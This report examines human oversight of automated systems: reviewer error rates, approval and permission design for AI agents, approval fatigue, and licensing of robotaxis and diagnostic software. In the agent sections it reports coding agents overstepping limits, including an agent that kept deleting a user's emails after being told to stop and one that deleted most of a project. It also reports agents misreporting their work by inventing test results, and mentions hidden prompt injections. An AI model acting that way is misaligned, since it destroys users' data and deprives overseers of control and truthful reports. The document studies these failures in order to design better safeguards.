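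A good test needs many cases. If a reviewer catches 30 of 50 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be from about 46 to 74 percent. The organisation must also test her on correct results to measure how often she overturns them. In the benefits example, the reviewer wrongly overturns 4 percent of correct decisions, and review would break even at about 3.2 percent. Distinguishing those two rates with reasonable confidence would take roughly 2,000 correct cases. A large employer could pool results from many reviewers, but a small one could probably detect only a very bad reviewer.

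Some critics want the law to require tests before a system goes on sale. An article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, recommended randomised trials as part of the conformity assessment for high-risk systems. It argued that if overseers could not prevent a system's biases, nobody should be allowed to use the system in that form. Its author had found in an experiment that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after several rounds with an explanation, so the recommendation assumes that some systems would fail the trials.

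The Act does not require such trials, and recruiters who know they are in one may read more carefully than usual. If overseers failed even under good conditions, that would be strong evidence against the system, but if they passed, the deployer would still need to check their performance in everyday work.

### Doubts among financial regulators

By 2026 some regulators were questioning whether a person should review individual outputs. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, May 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, considered overall accountability more important. On this view, a bank should be responsible for the whole process that produces its loan decisions, and having a clerk look at each decision does not fulfill that responsibility.

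Banks and insurers had already raised similar doubts at three meetings in late 2025, described in the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables Feb 2026* (2026). Firms said that AI agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop, and several wanted risk managers to put more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system can do. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of its expert group said that keeping a person in the loop may become "increasingly strained" as firms adopt agents. Firms have an interest in this conclusion because reviewers cost money, but it is consistent with much of the experimental evidence.

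In a consultation report published in June 2026, the Financial Stability Board still considers human approval of every decision potentially appropriate where accuracy matters more than speed, as with a health insurance claim. It also recommends checks on the overseers. Financial institutions should assess whether oversight is effective, reward staff for the quality of their reviews, and record when staff override the AI. People who helped build a system should not monitor it afterwards. Institutions should investigate if staff approve everything an agent recommends, or override it so often that it seems faulty.

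The FSB also describes using AI to monitor AI and alert a person when something looks wrong. This would help a bank with hundreds of systems and few reviewers, but staff may come to take the lack of an alert as proof that nothing is wrong. A bank could test for that by planting errors that the monitoring software is known to miss.

Making senior managers accountable for the whole process partly addresses Elish's concern, because a clerk who had three minutes for each file would no longer be the obvious person to blame. It also gives the managers a reason to find out how many errors the clerk catches. But a manager who reads monthly totals will not see individual applications, so a wrongly refused borrower still needs someone else to notice the error in time.

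## Approvals and permissions for AI agents

Someone who uses an AI agent has to supervise a series of actions, not just one finished recommendation, and many of those actions take effect before the task is done. Companies therefore restrict what an agent can access and set rules for which actions it may take alone, which need approval and which are forbidden. They also log its actions and provide ways to stop it and undo its work. Much of the evidence on these limits comes from coding agents, which write and run software on the user's computer.

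### One coding task, from instruction to finished change

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an agent to fix a bug that puts the wrong date on invoices. Before it starts, she gives it access to the folder with the invoicing code, but not to the customer database or her own documents. A sandbox, a closed-off environment where the agent's commands run, can enforce that limit. A written instruction is much less reliable. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to.

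*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a software gate that sorts each action an agent proposes in three stages. Rules that forbid dangerous actions come first and override everything else. Other rules then let low-risk actions through, and a person decides whatever is left. The sorting depends on whether someone could undo the action and how much damage it would do if it were wrong.

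The agent reads the code, finds the faulty function and runs the shop's existing tests, all without asking. It then needs to edit two files. Whether it needs permission depends on the product. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked by default before every file change and every command, according to the company's March 2026 post *Auto mode for Claude Code*. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared six coding tools and found that three let the agent change any file in the project without asking.

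Next the agent tries to install a date library from the internet. This would bring outside code onto the developer's computer, so an approval prompt appears. A good prompt would name the library, its source and the files it would change. Many prompts show only a line of code, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that some give no context at all, which leaves the user "essentially guessing". If the developer refuses, she may object to this library or to all outside code, but a "deny" button does not distinguish between the two.

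While looking for a time-zone setting, the agent tries to open the file that holds the password for the shop's payment system. A rule blocks the attempt without an approval prompt, because the developer might approve it by mistake and nobody can make a leaked password secret again.

The agent then starts to rewrite the whole invoicing module, and the developer presses stop. The stop control has to work from outside the agent, since an agent that ignores one instruction may ignore another. Stopping the agent leaves the half-finished rewrite in place. YoloFS, an experimental file system built by Zhong and colleagues, keeps every change separate from the original files and saves a snapshot after each command, so the developer or the agent can return to the snapshot from before the rewrite.

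When the agent finishes, the developer reads the list of changed files and accepts the changes, which the agent cannot accept itself. Publishing the fix to the live shop needs a separate approval. The log records what the agent read, changed and tried to open. With the kind of agent identity that NIST is working on, the log could also show that the agent, not the developer, took those actions.

### When agents damage files

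Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dating from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 described actual harm, 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 described a weakness that had not yet caused harm. Among the cases where the report made clear whether the user could recover, 40 percent involved some permanent loss. In 42 percent of the cases, the harm reached beyond the project, for example to personal files or passwords.

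The agent's own account of what had happened was unreliable. In 68 percent of the cases with a record of its reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in another 11 percent it gave a false account, for example by inventing test results.

User review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt gave too little information about what the command would do (a few reports had both problems). One user turned off protection against deletion so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project. People rarely post about sessions in which nothing went wrong, so the reports cannot show how often such losses occur.

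Researchers tested YoloFS by giving Claude Code 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden harm, such as a formatting tool that also deleted documentation. YoloFS showed the agent the effects of each command, and the agent noticed and reversed the harm in eight tasks. In the other three it mistook the damage for normal behaviour, but the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, the agent succeeded about as often with YoloFS as without it, and users had to respond 0.4 times per task on average instead of 0.9.

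Each of the 11 projects had at most 41 lines of code, so damage was easier to notice than it would be in a real shop's software. In the three cases the agent missed, noticing the damage depended on the user reading the final list of changes carefully.

### The arithmetic of approval fatigue

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in a day, and a reviewer needs three minutes to check each one properly. In an eight-hour day, she can check 160 of them. Checking all 1,000 would take 50 hours, so the company would need seven reviewers for one agent. If she tried to check them all herself in one day, she would have less than 29 seconds for each.

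People often go faster than that. In Yan's experiment, participants who had to approve every action spent about eight seconds on each. At that speed the reviewer could get through all 1,000 actions in a little over two hours, but Yan's participants approved 40 percent of the actions that went beyond what they had asked for.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue as the point when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97 percent of the agent's prompts. That figure alone does not prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been harmless.

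Anthropic also tested reviewers with commands it knew to be dangerous. Hyrax, a software blog, reports that human testers caught 143 of 1,053 (13.6 percent), while an automatic classifier blocked 937 (89 percent). People blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue made reviewers much worse, but shorter shifts would not fix the problem, because even fresh reviewers missed about five dangerous commands in six. Reviewers may not have understood the commands, or may have expected them to be safe.

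In August 2026 Anthropic made automatic review the default for individual and team subscribers. The company says automatic review matched or beat manual review on every measure tested, and that business customers who use it complete about 25 percent more code changes. But Anthropic benefits when agents run longer without interruption, and the customers who chose automatic review may have been more productive anyway. The classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, so users still need a sandbox and a way to undo changes.

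Software practitioners describe similar habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 of them and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Just under half said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. One interviewee complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds". A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher because people tend to make themselves look good in surveys. But about three-quarters said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

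### Prompts, automatic review and users' own rules

If people tire of deciding case by case, they might do better by setting rules beforehand. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant as it proposed 18 actions over the same day of emails and travel. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, and seven were overreaches, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

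One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten to the user. The third group first set four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Design | People | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions blocked | Overreaching actions approved when the user was asked |
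|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Automatic review | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Users' own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The users' own rules gave the weakest protection. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the difference from the first group was still statistically reliable, but the difference from the second was not. Yan first assigned people at random, then recruited extra participants only for the rules group. Excluding those extra participants gave a similar result but left only 16 people in that group.

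The main reason is that participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and "never" for only 16, so most overreaching actions still prompted them for approval. They approved two-thirds of these requests. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 individually, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

The reason they approved so many is less clear. People who had chosen "never" for an action were not prompted about it, which removed some likely refusals from the count. But counting all 31 automatic blocks as refusals would still give an approval rate of 58 percent. Writing rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the danger, although the experiment did not test this.

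The categories were also broad. A ban on spending would have stopped the lounge pass, but also the airport ride the user had asked for. Breadth doesn't explain the choices about private information, because every action in that category of the experiment was an overreach. Only ten of the 35 participants chose "never" for it. If all 35 had, the group would have blocked 54 percent of overreaching actions, about the same as with automatic review. Participants could not have known this when they wrote the rules, which is a good reason for software to show users examples of what a rule would cover before they choose it.

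Yan also suggests that software could learn narrower rules from repeated decisions, such as allowing messages to one colleague, and ask the user to confirm them. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline instead of a real preference. Turning those approvals into standing permissions could make a tired user's carelessness permanent, so confirming a rule would need to take more thought than another click.

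The automatic reviewer's task was easy in this experiment because it referred all seven overreaching actions to the user. A person approved every one that went ahead in that group. Reducing the prompts from 18 to ten did not make people stricter, which suggests that fatigue was not yet the problem in a session of about 11 minutes. Participants in all three groups felt similarly in control, so a customer satisfaction survey would not have revealed the weaker protection.

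### Checking the work afterwards

Many users prefer to let an agent finish and then check the result. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this kind of checking, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and records its steps in text and screenshots.

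In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

The second study compared ways of summarising a finished task. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39 percent of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 percent of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. The comparison is rough because participants used each design on different tasks.

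The researchers then built the list into a new interface with links to the evidence. Participants who correctly spotted an error took an average of 230 seconds, down from 271 with the old interface. Overall accuracy was 77 percent, up from 73 percent, which is not a meaningful difference with so few people. Participants who wrongly accepted an answer were more confident than with the old interface, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6. The researchers suspect that green check marks beside requirements the agent had not really met may have contributed.

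The developer with the invoice bug could make the same mistake. The summary "Date function corrected, all tests passed" sounds reasonable even if the agent assumed every foreign customer uses the same date format. She would be more likely to catch the error if the summary stated that assumption, but she would still have to know it was wrong.

### The argument that oversight weakens the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the way agents are currently designed makes people worse at supervising them, or in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". Users who face more steps than they can review begin to rely on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation. Because the agent does the underlying work, they also get less practice at it and become less able to recognise mistakes.

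The argument builds on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is for the rare times it fails.

Mitchell and colleagues add that training could reinforce the problem. Companies often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired users approve plans that are confident and easy to skim, training on those approvals would produce more such plans, which would make careful review less likely. This is plausible, but they do not measure it in a real product.

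The proposed remedies extend beyond the approval screen to how employers organise reviews. A developer could have the user record her own view before seeing the agent's, group related changes for review, and let software check whatever requires no judgement. An employer could schedule breaks, rotate reviewers, plant known errors and have staff regularly work without the agent. It could also bar anyone who benefits from an agent's output from approving it. Some remedies have drawbacks. Timing how long staff spend on each review, for example, is a form of workplace surveillance, and staff who know about it may just wait before they click.

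One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for someone to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. They say better explanations and logs would help but not solve the problem, because these depend on the same attention that prolonged use reduces. The Magentic-UI studies give this reply some support, since a clearer display saved time without making people much more accurate. Others expect better-aligned agents to make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated such agents, and that training them on the approvals of inattentive users would teach them from the same flawed decisions.

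The evidence for fatigue is stronger than the evidence for lasting loss of skill. Anthropic's testers became less vigilant within a session, but a night's sleep might reverse that. Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on self-reports and on research into other kinds of automation for their evidence about people who supervise agents. The fall in doctors' detection rates after hospitals introduced AI is consistent with their argument, but those doctors were doing a different kind of work.

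### Asking only about what matters

When reviewers have limited time, an agent should ask them to check the actions that could do serious harm or can't be undone. Suppose a company's agent takes 1,000 actions a day, and the company lets it take 850 of them without approval because they are minor and reversible. At three minutes each, a reviewer can check the other 150 in 450 minutes. If ten of the 1,000 actions are harmful and nine of those are among the 150, she will see nine harmful actions. Even if she checked 160 actions at random instead, she would see an average of only 1.6.

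The benefit depends on sorting the actions correctly. Yan tested a language model that sorted agents' tools by their consequences. In a simulation of "never" rules, it failed to stop 14 percent of the tools it should have stopped, and wrongly stopped 4 percent of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11 percent but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7 percent. The model made some of its mistakes with high confidence, so the user would not have been asked about them.

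An action's type doesn't reliably indicate how serious it is. Deleting a backed-up file is harmless, while overwriting a file that has no backup may be permanent. Salerno and colleagues want approval prompts to show whether and how the user can undo an action. File systems like YoloFS make more actions reversible, so fewer need approval, but they cannot undo a sent email or a payment.

Actions that are harmless on their own can cause harm in combination. An agent might be allowed to read the customer list and to email a supplier, even though nobody would let it send the supplier that list. One of the four approval screens in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) therefore links each request to earlier actions and their combined consequences.

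Users can also approve an agent's plan once instead of approving each step. According to Hyrax, Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans but approve nearly all individual prompts. This suggests that they read plans more carefully, though plans may also be wrong more often than single commands. An agent can depart from an approved plan when it meets an obstacle, so the user still needs to check the finished work.

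*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found that only screening by risk was likely to provide both strong security and few interruptions, and that no product on the market used it. Anthropic's automatic review, which became a default three months later, seems close to this approach.

Users do not have to set every limit themselves. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62 percent of respondents said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56 percent said the same of full administrator rights. Yan's participants mostly chose "ask" even where "never" would have had no drawback for them. An employer could block both kinds of access by default and require a separate request for exceptions. That would slow down the minority with a good reason for such access, but it would spare everyone else a decision they might get wrong when tired.

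## Licences to operate without constant supervision

Checking each of a system's actions takes more attention than most people can give. Regulators of cars and medical devices have sometimes stopped requiring such checks. They license a system to act alone once its maker has shown that it is safe enough, and they can revoke the licence.

The steps are much the same in both fields. The company defines where the system may work and what it may do, then gathers evidence, and the regulator decides whether to approve the system. Once the system is in use, the company monitors it and reports incidents. The regulator can then extend, narrow or suspend the permission. People still oversee the system by judging its record, but they leave individual decisions to it.

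### Driver assistance and self-driving

Whether a car needs this kind of licence depends on who has to watch the road. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the American road safety institute IIHS, explains the levels that the engineering body SAE International uses to classify automated driving. At Level 2, which includes Ford's BlueCruise, the driver must stay alert and ready to take over at all times. At Level 3, the driver can stop watching in certain conditions but must respond when prompted. A Level 4 car drives itself under certain conditions without human supervision. A Level 5 car could drive itself anywhere, but none exists yet.

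IIHS notes that supervising a Level 2 car is tiring and that many drivers trust the technology too much. A Level 4 car avoids these problems because it needs no supervising driver, but this also means nobody inside will correct its mistakes. It is therefore very important to keep the car to the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions it can handle, which are called its operational design domain.

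Regulators can expand a system's domain after licensing it, as California did for the robotaxi company Waymo. Until 21 November 2025, Waymo's state permit covered the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and an area mainly within the Los Angeles city limits, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. The state then approved a larger area. CPUC's *Waymo Operational Design Domain Map* shows the larger area in northern California in lighter shading.

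### California's permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits, under rules it updated in April 2026. A company must test its cars with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to run a commercial service. The trade magazine Automotive Fleet reports that each test phase must cover at least 50,000 miles for cars and 500,000 for heavy vehicles. The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that the hardware, software and operations are safe enough. It needs separate approval from the California Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers.

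Meeting the mileage requirement proves little by itself. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports a rate of 4.06 crashes per million miles for human drivers, so an average driver would expect only 0.2 crashes in 50,000 miles. Under a common statistical rule of thumb, an event that never happens in *n* trials could still have a true rate as high as 3/*n*. A car that finished a phase without a crash could therefore have a true rate of up to 60 crashes per million miles, about 15 times the human rate. The DMV therefore has to rely mainly on the safety case and on what happens after approval.

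The DMV may revoke a permit if it finds an "unreasonable risk" or an "imminent hazard". The legal blog Inside Global Tech points out that the rules do not define unreasonable risk. The lack of a definition lets the department respond to dangers nobody predicted, but a company cannot know beforehand how many incidents would lead the department to revoke its permit.

### How Cruise lost its permits

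In August 2023 the utilities commission let Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. About a week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV had the company halve its fleet while the agency investigated. On 2 October a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped. It then began to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

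The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise had shown officials a video that ended before the dragging, and the officials learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown them the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired found that staff had tried to show the full video but had not mentioned the dragging, and that internet problems had probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly.

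Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide two days after the suspension. In November 2024 it admitted filing a false report with federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the next month.

The suspension came three weeks after the crash, which is fast for a regulator, but it depended on another agency having the missing facts. When a car has no driver, the company holds most of the evidence about what the car did, so how well a licence works depends on the quality of the company's incident reports.

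### Waymo's ban from freeways

The DMV acted more narrowly against Waymo in November 2026. Waymo had begun offering public freeway rides a year earlier, and in April 2026 its cars drove into freeway construction zones. According to the recall notice quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, the software failed to recognise the zones or put too much priority on avoiding other hazards. Waymo paused freeway rides in May, recalled 3,871 vehicles in June and later resumed the service.

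On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. In KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, a DMV spokesperson called the operations an "imminent hazard" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working.

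Waymo can still carry passengers on California streets other than freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that it plans to continue testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. The company said the Highway 101 incident caused no collisions or injuries. It also paused freeway rides in other states, where California's DMV has no authority. Within days of the ban, it issued two more federal recalls, which Sinkewicz (2026) describes in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*. To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show that its cars reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

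The DMV could remove one type of road and leave the rest of the service running because the service had a defined domain. The case also shows how hard it is to judge a repair, since the cars entered construction zones again after a recall, a pause and earlier DMV restrictions. Other faults had been discovered only once the cars were in service. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* lists earlier recalls over flooded roads, stopped school buses, chains and gates.

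### Whether driverless cars crash less

The best independent comparison comes from IIHS, which examined crash reports filed from 2021 to 2024. American companies had to report even trivial incidents, such as a car scraping its underside on a ramp, while about half of human drivers' crashes go unreported. The researchers therefore removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, then judged which of the remaining 736 a person would typically have reported to the police. They counted 159, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

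Waymo publishes its own comparison, which is larger and more recent. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, applied the same method to an earlier 56.7 million miles.

| | IIHS | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | About 50 million, to 2024 | 271.3 million, to June 2026 |
| Crashes counted | Those a person would typically report to police | Those in which anyone was hurt |
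| Waymo's crashes per million miles | 1.28 | 0.67 |
| Human drivers' crashes per million miles | 4.06 | 3.77 |
| Difference | 68% fewer | 82% fewer |

Both comparisons strongly suggest that Waymo's cars are safer than average drivers on the streets where they operate. The IIHS figure is based on only 64 crashes, so chance alone leaves a range of roughly 60 to 76 percent. The reduction varied by city, from 76 percent in Phoenix to 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its crash rate was 4 percent higher than that of human drivers. No such comparison exists for other companies, because companies do not have to report their mileage and only Waymo does so voluntarily.

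Waymo also reports 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, or about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. It gives no separate figure for deaths. At the national average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, one would expect only about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven, which is too few for a reliable comparison.

Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways because the company has driven too few miles on them. Its record on city streets was therefore little help in deciding whether its cars could handle a closed lane on Highway 101. Evidence from one part of a domain may not apply to another, so regulators have good reason to approve extensions separately.

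The average for human drivers also includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re partly addressed this by comparing Waymo's cars with newer human-driven cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90 percent fewer injury claims than the newer human-driven cars.

### Britain's responsible parties

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, which is a higher standard than the average driver. A vehicle passes the self-driving test only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in order to intervene. According to the law firm SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, each authorisation must specify where and in what circumstances the vehicle passes the test.

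The Act assigns responsibility before anything goes wrong. Every authorised vehicle needs an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives. If the vehicle can travel without a responsible person inside, a licensed operator must also oversee it. For example, the operator would have to deal with a robotaxi that stopped on a level crossing.

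Some vehicles will still have a "user-in-charge", which Part 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines as someone who is in a position to control the vehicle but is not controlling it. If the car runs a red light while driving itself, she generally commits no offence. She remains responsible for things like insurance, and for the driving once the car has asked her to take over and given her enough time to respond. The operator of the Uber test car in Arizona did not have this protection.

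Regulators can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. Schedule 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* includes a faster procedure for urgent cases and a right of appeal. The Act also makes it a crime to withhold or falsify certain safety information, so a British regulator would have a specific offence to charge in a case like Cruise's.

Most of this is not yet in operation. In June 2025 the government said it would implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* records that the part on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026. Companies can therefore seek permission for robotaxi services before the main scheme starts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain* mentions trials by Waymo,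 Wayve and Baidu.

### The UN regulation

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules have two versions because countries approve cars differently. One is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, so a car approved in Germany would not need a second technical approval in Japan. The other also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars, but it becomes binding only when a government writes it into national law.

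GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the second version, which requires a manufacturer to run a safety management system, test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and present a safety case. The manufacturer must then monitor the vehicles in use and report on them. These steps are nearly the same as California's, but a common method would spare companies from proving the same thing differently in each country.

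The mutual-recognition version was not yet in force in early December 2026. A United Nations notice (2026) gives governments six months to object to the draft, which the Secretary-General received on 28 July, so it cannot become final before late January 2027. The motoring federation FIA supports the rules but cautions in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that they are a beginning, not the "definitive validation" of the technology. Even a fully approved car will need permission under local traffic and taxi rules.

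### Diagnosis without a doctor

California forbids insurers' software from refusing care by itself, but federal regulators have allowed software to make some diagnoses without a doctor. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first such system in any field of medicine. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can cause blindness. A clinic assistant photographs the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months. No doctor has to interpret the images.

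The company's founder, Michael Abràmoff, and his colleagues published the main trial in 2018. They recruited 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and compared the software's results with those of an expert reading centre, which used more detailed images. Of the 819 people they could analyse, 198 had more than mild disease, and the software detected 173 of them (87 percent). It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 (90 percent). Both rates exceeded the targets the researchers had set beforehand, 85 percent and 82.5 percent.

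In ordinary use, the system would have told the 25 people it missed to come back in a year, and no doctor would have looked at their images. Whether that is acceptable depends on what would have happened otherwise, since even a specialist who catches every case can't examine patients who don't attend. In a randomised trial of 164 young people with diabetes, published in 2024, Risa Wolf and colleagues found that everyone offered the AI examination at their diabetes clinic completed it, while only 22 percent of those referred to an eye specialist had an examination within six months.

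The authorisation covered only adults aged 22 or over with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and it required a particular camera. These limits work like an operational design domain, though a clinic is much easier to control than a road. The company also took out malpractice insurance and accepted liability for the system's diagnostic errors, so that family doctors would not be responsible for readings they had not made.

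Under a 2016 law, the FDA does not regulate some software that only advises doctors, provided the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images. For other advisory software, it gives developers a reason to keep a doctor formally involved, even if she seldom disagrees with the software.

### Updates approved in advance

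A licence for one version of a program soon goes out of date. Since December 2022, American law has let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, the plan should describe the intended changes, include a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks.

Suppose a company wants its retinal test to work with a second camera. Its plan might require the software to detect at least 85 percent of cases in a new set of images from that camera. The company can release the update without another application only if the software meets that target. The company could not use the plan to add a test for glaucoma, because every change must stay within the device's intended use.

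The plan saves time for both sides and makes the company commit to a pass mark before testing. But the company runs the tests and judges the results itself, and the FDA may not examine the records unless it inspects the company or something goes wrong. A series of individually acceptable updates could also leave the software very different from the version in the original trial. A regulator could limit this risk by requiring a comparison with that version after a fixed number of updates.

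### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah extended the approach from diagnosis to treatment in January 2026. Under a state programme that relaxes rules for AI trials, it allowed Doctronic's software to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions without a doctor approving each one. The trial covered about 190 common drugs and excluded painkillers, ADHD drugs and injections. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the software acted alone.

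This trial resembles California's supervised test phase on a smaller scale and has the same statistical weakness. If the doctors found no serious errors in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2 percent. Doctors can find common faults in the early reviews but not a rare interaction between two drugs, so the trial also needs a way to find patients who were harmed later. That is harder than counting crashes, because patients who become ill may not connect the illness with a renewal, and their doctors may not know that software issued the prescription.

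### Why general-purpose agents fit badly

A licence requires a bounded task, measurable harm, and a company responsible for the system. The retinal test meets all three conditions. Robotaxis meet them less clearly, since roads contain situations that nobody listed in advance. A general-purpose agent with access to email, a browser and a payment account largely fails the first condition, so testing how well it books travel reveals little about how it handles a legal dispute.

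The harm an AI agent does is also hard to measure. Car crashes are visible, police record many of them, and researchers can calculate how often they happen per mile driven. But an agent might put a wrong estimate in a report or offend a customer without anyone noticing. For example, the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected could not show how often coding agents damage files. There is also no good record of how often human assistants make the same mistakes.

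Agents are in some ways easier to test. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would produce 50,000 trials in less than two months, and a company can run many copies at once. But thousands of routine file edits are little evidence of how the agent will act the first time it has to cancel a contract. Agents also face people who try to trick them, for example by hiding instructions in a web page. An attacker who finds a method that works can repeat it until someone notices, so a low error rate in ordinary use would be a poor guide to the danger.

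Responsibility is divided too. One company may develop the model, another build the agent and a third supply its tools, while the user writes the instructions. If the agent sends confidential prices to a competitor, each can blame the others. A regulator could name one of the companies as the licence holder, as Britain does for self-driving cars, but that company would need enough control over the others to correct a fault. It would also need to know when the model changed, because an update could invalidate the tests.

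These objections are weaker for an agent with a single job. An online shop could license its own agent to refund orders of up to £50 after staff had checked several thousand of its decisions. The shop could audit a random sample of refunds each week and suspend the agent if wrongful refunds passed a fixed limit. It would know the number of refunds, the cost of each mistake and who was responsible. If the shop let the agent negotiate with suppliers too, it would have to start the tests again.

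## Developers' own rules for training, release and pauses

American and European law does not require a licence to train or release a general-purpose AI model. The largest developers decide for themselves whether to train or release a model, under written policies known as safety frameworks. These frameworks apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and deal mainly with catastrophic harms such as a biological attack.

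### How a safety framework works

A developer first names a dangerous capability, such as breaking into well-defended computers, and sets a threshold for it. It tests its models against the threshold and decides which safeguards to require for models that reach it. Someone then decides whether staff, and later the public, may use the model. If the safeguards fall short, the developer should hold the model back or stop training it. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* described much the same steps in 2023, including being prepared to pause.

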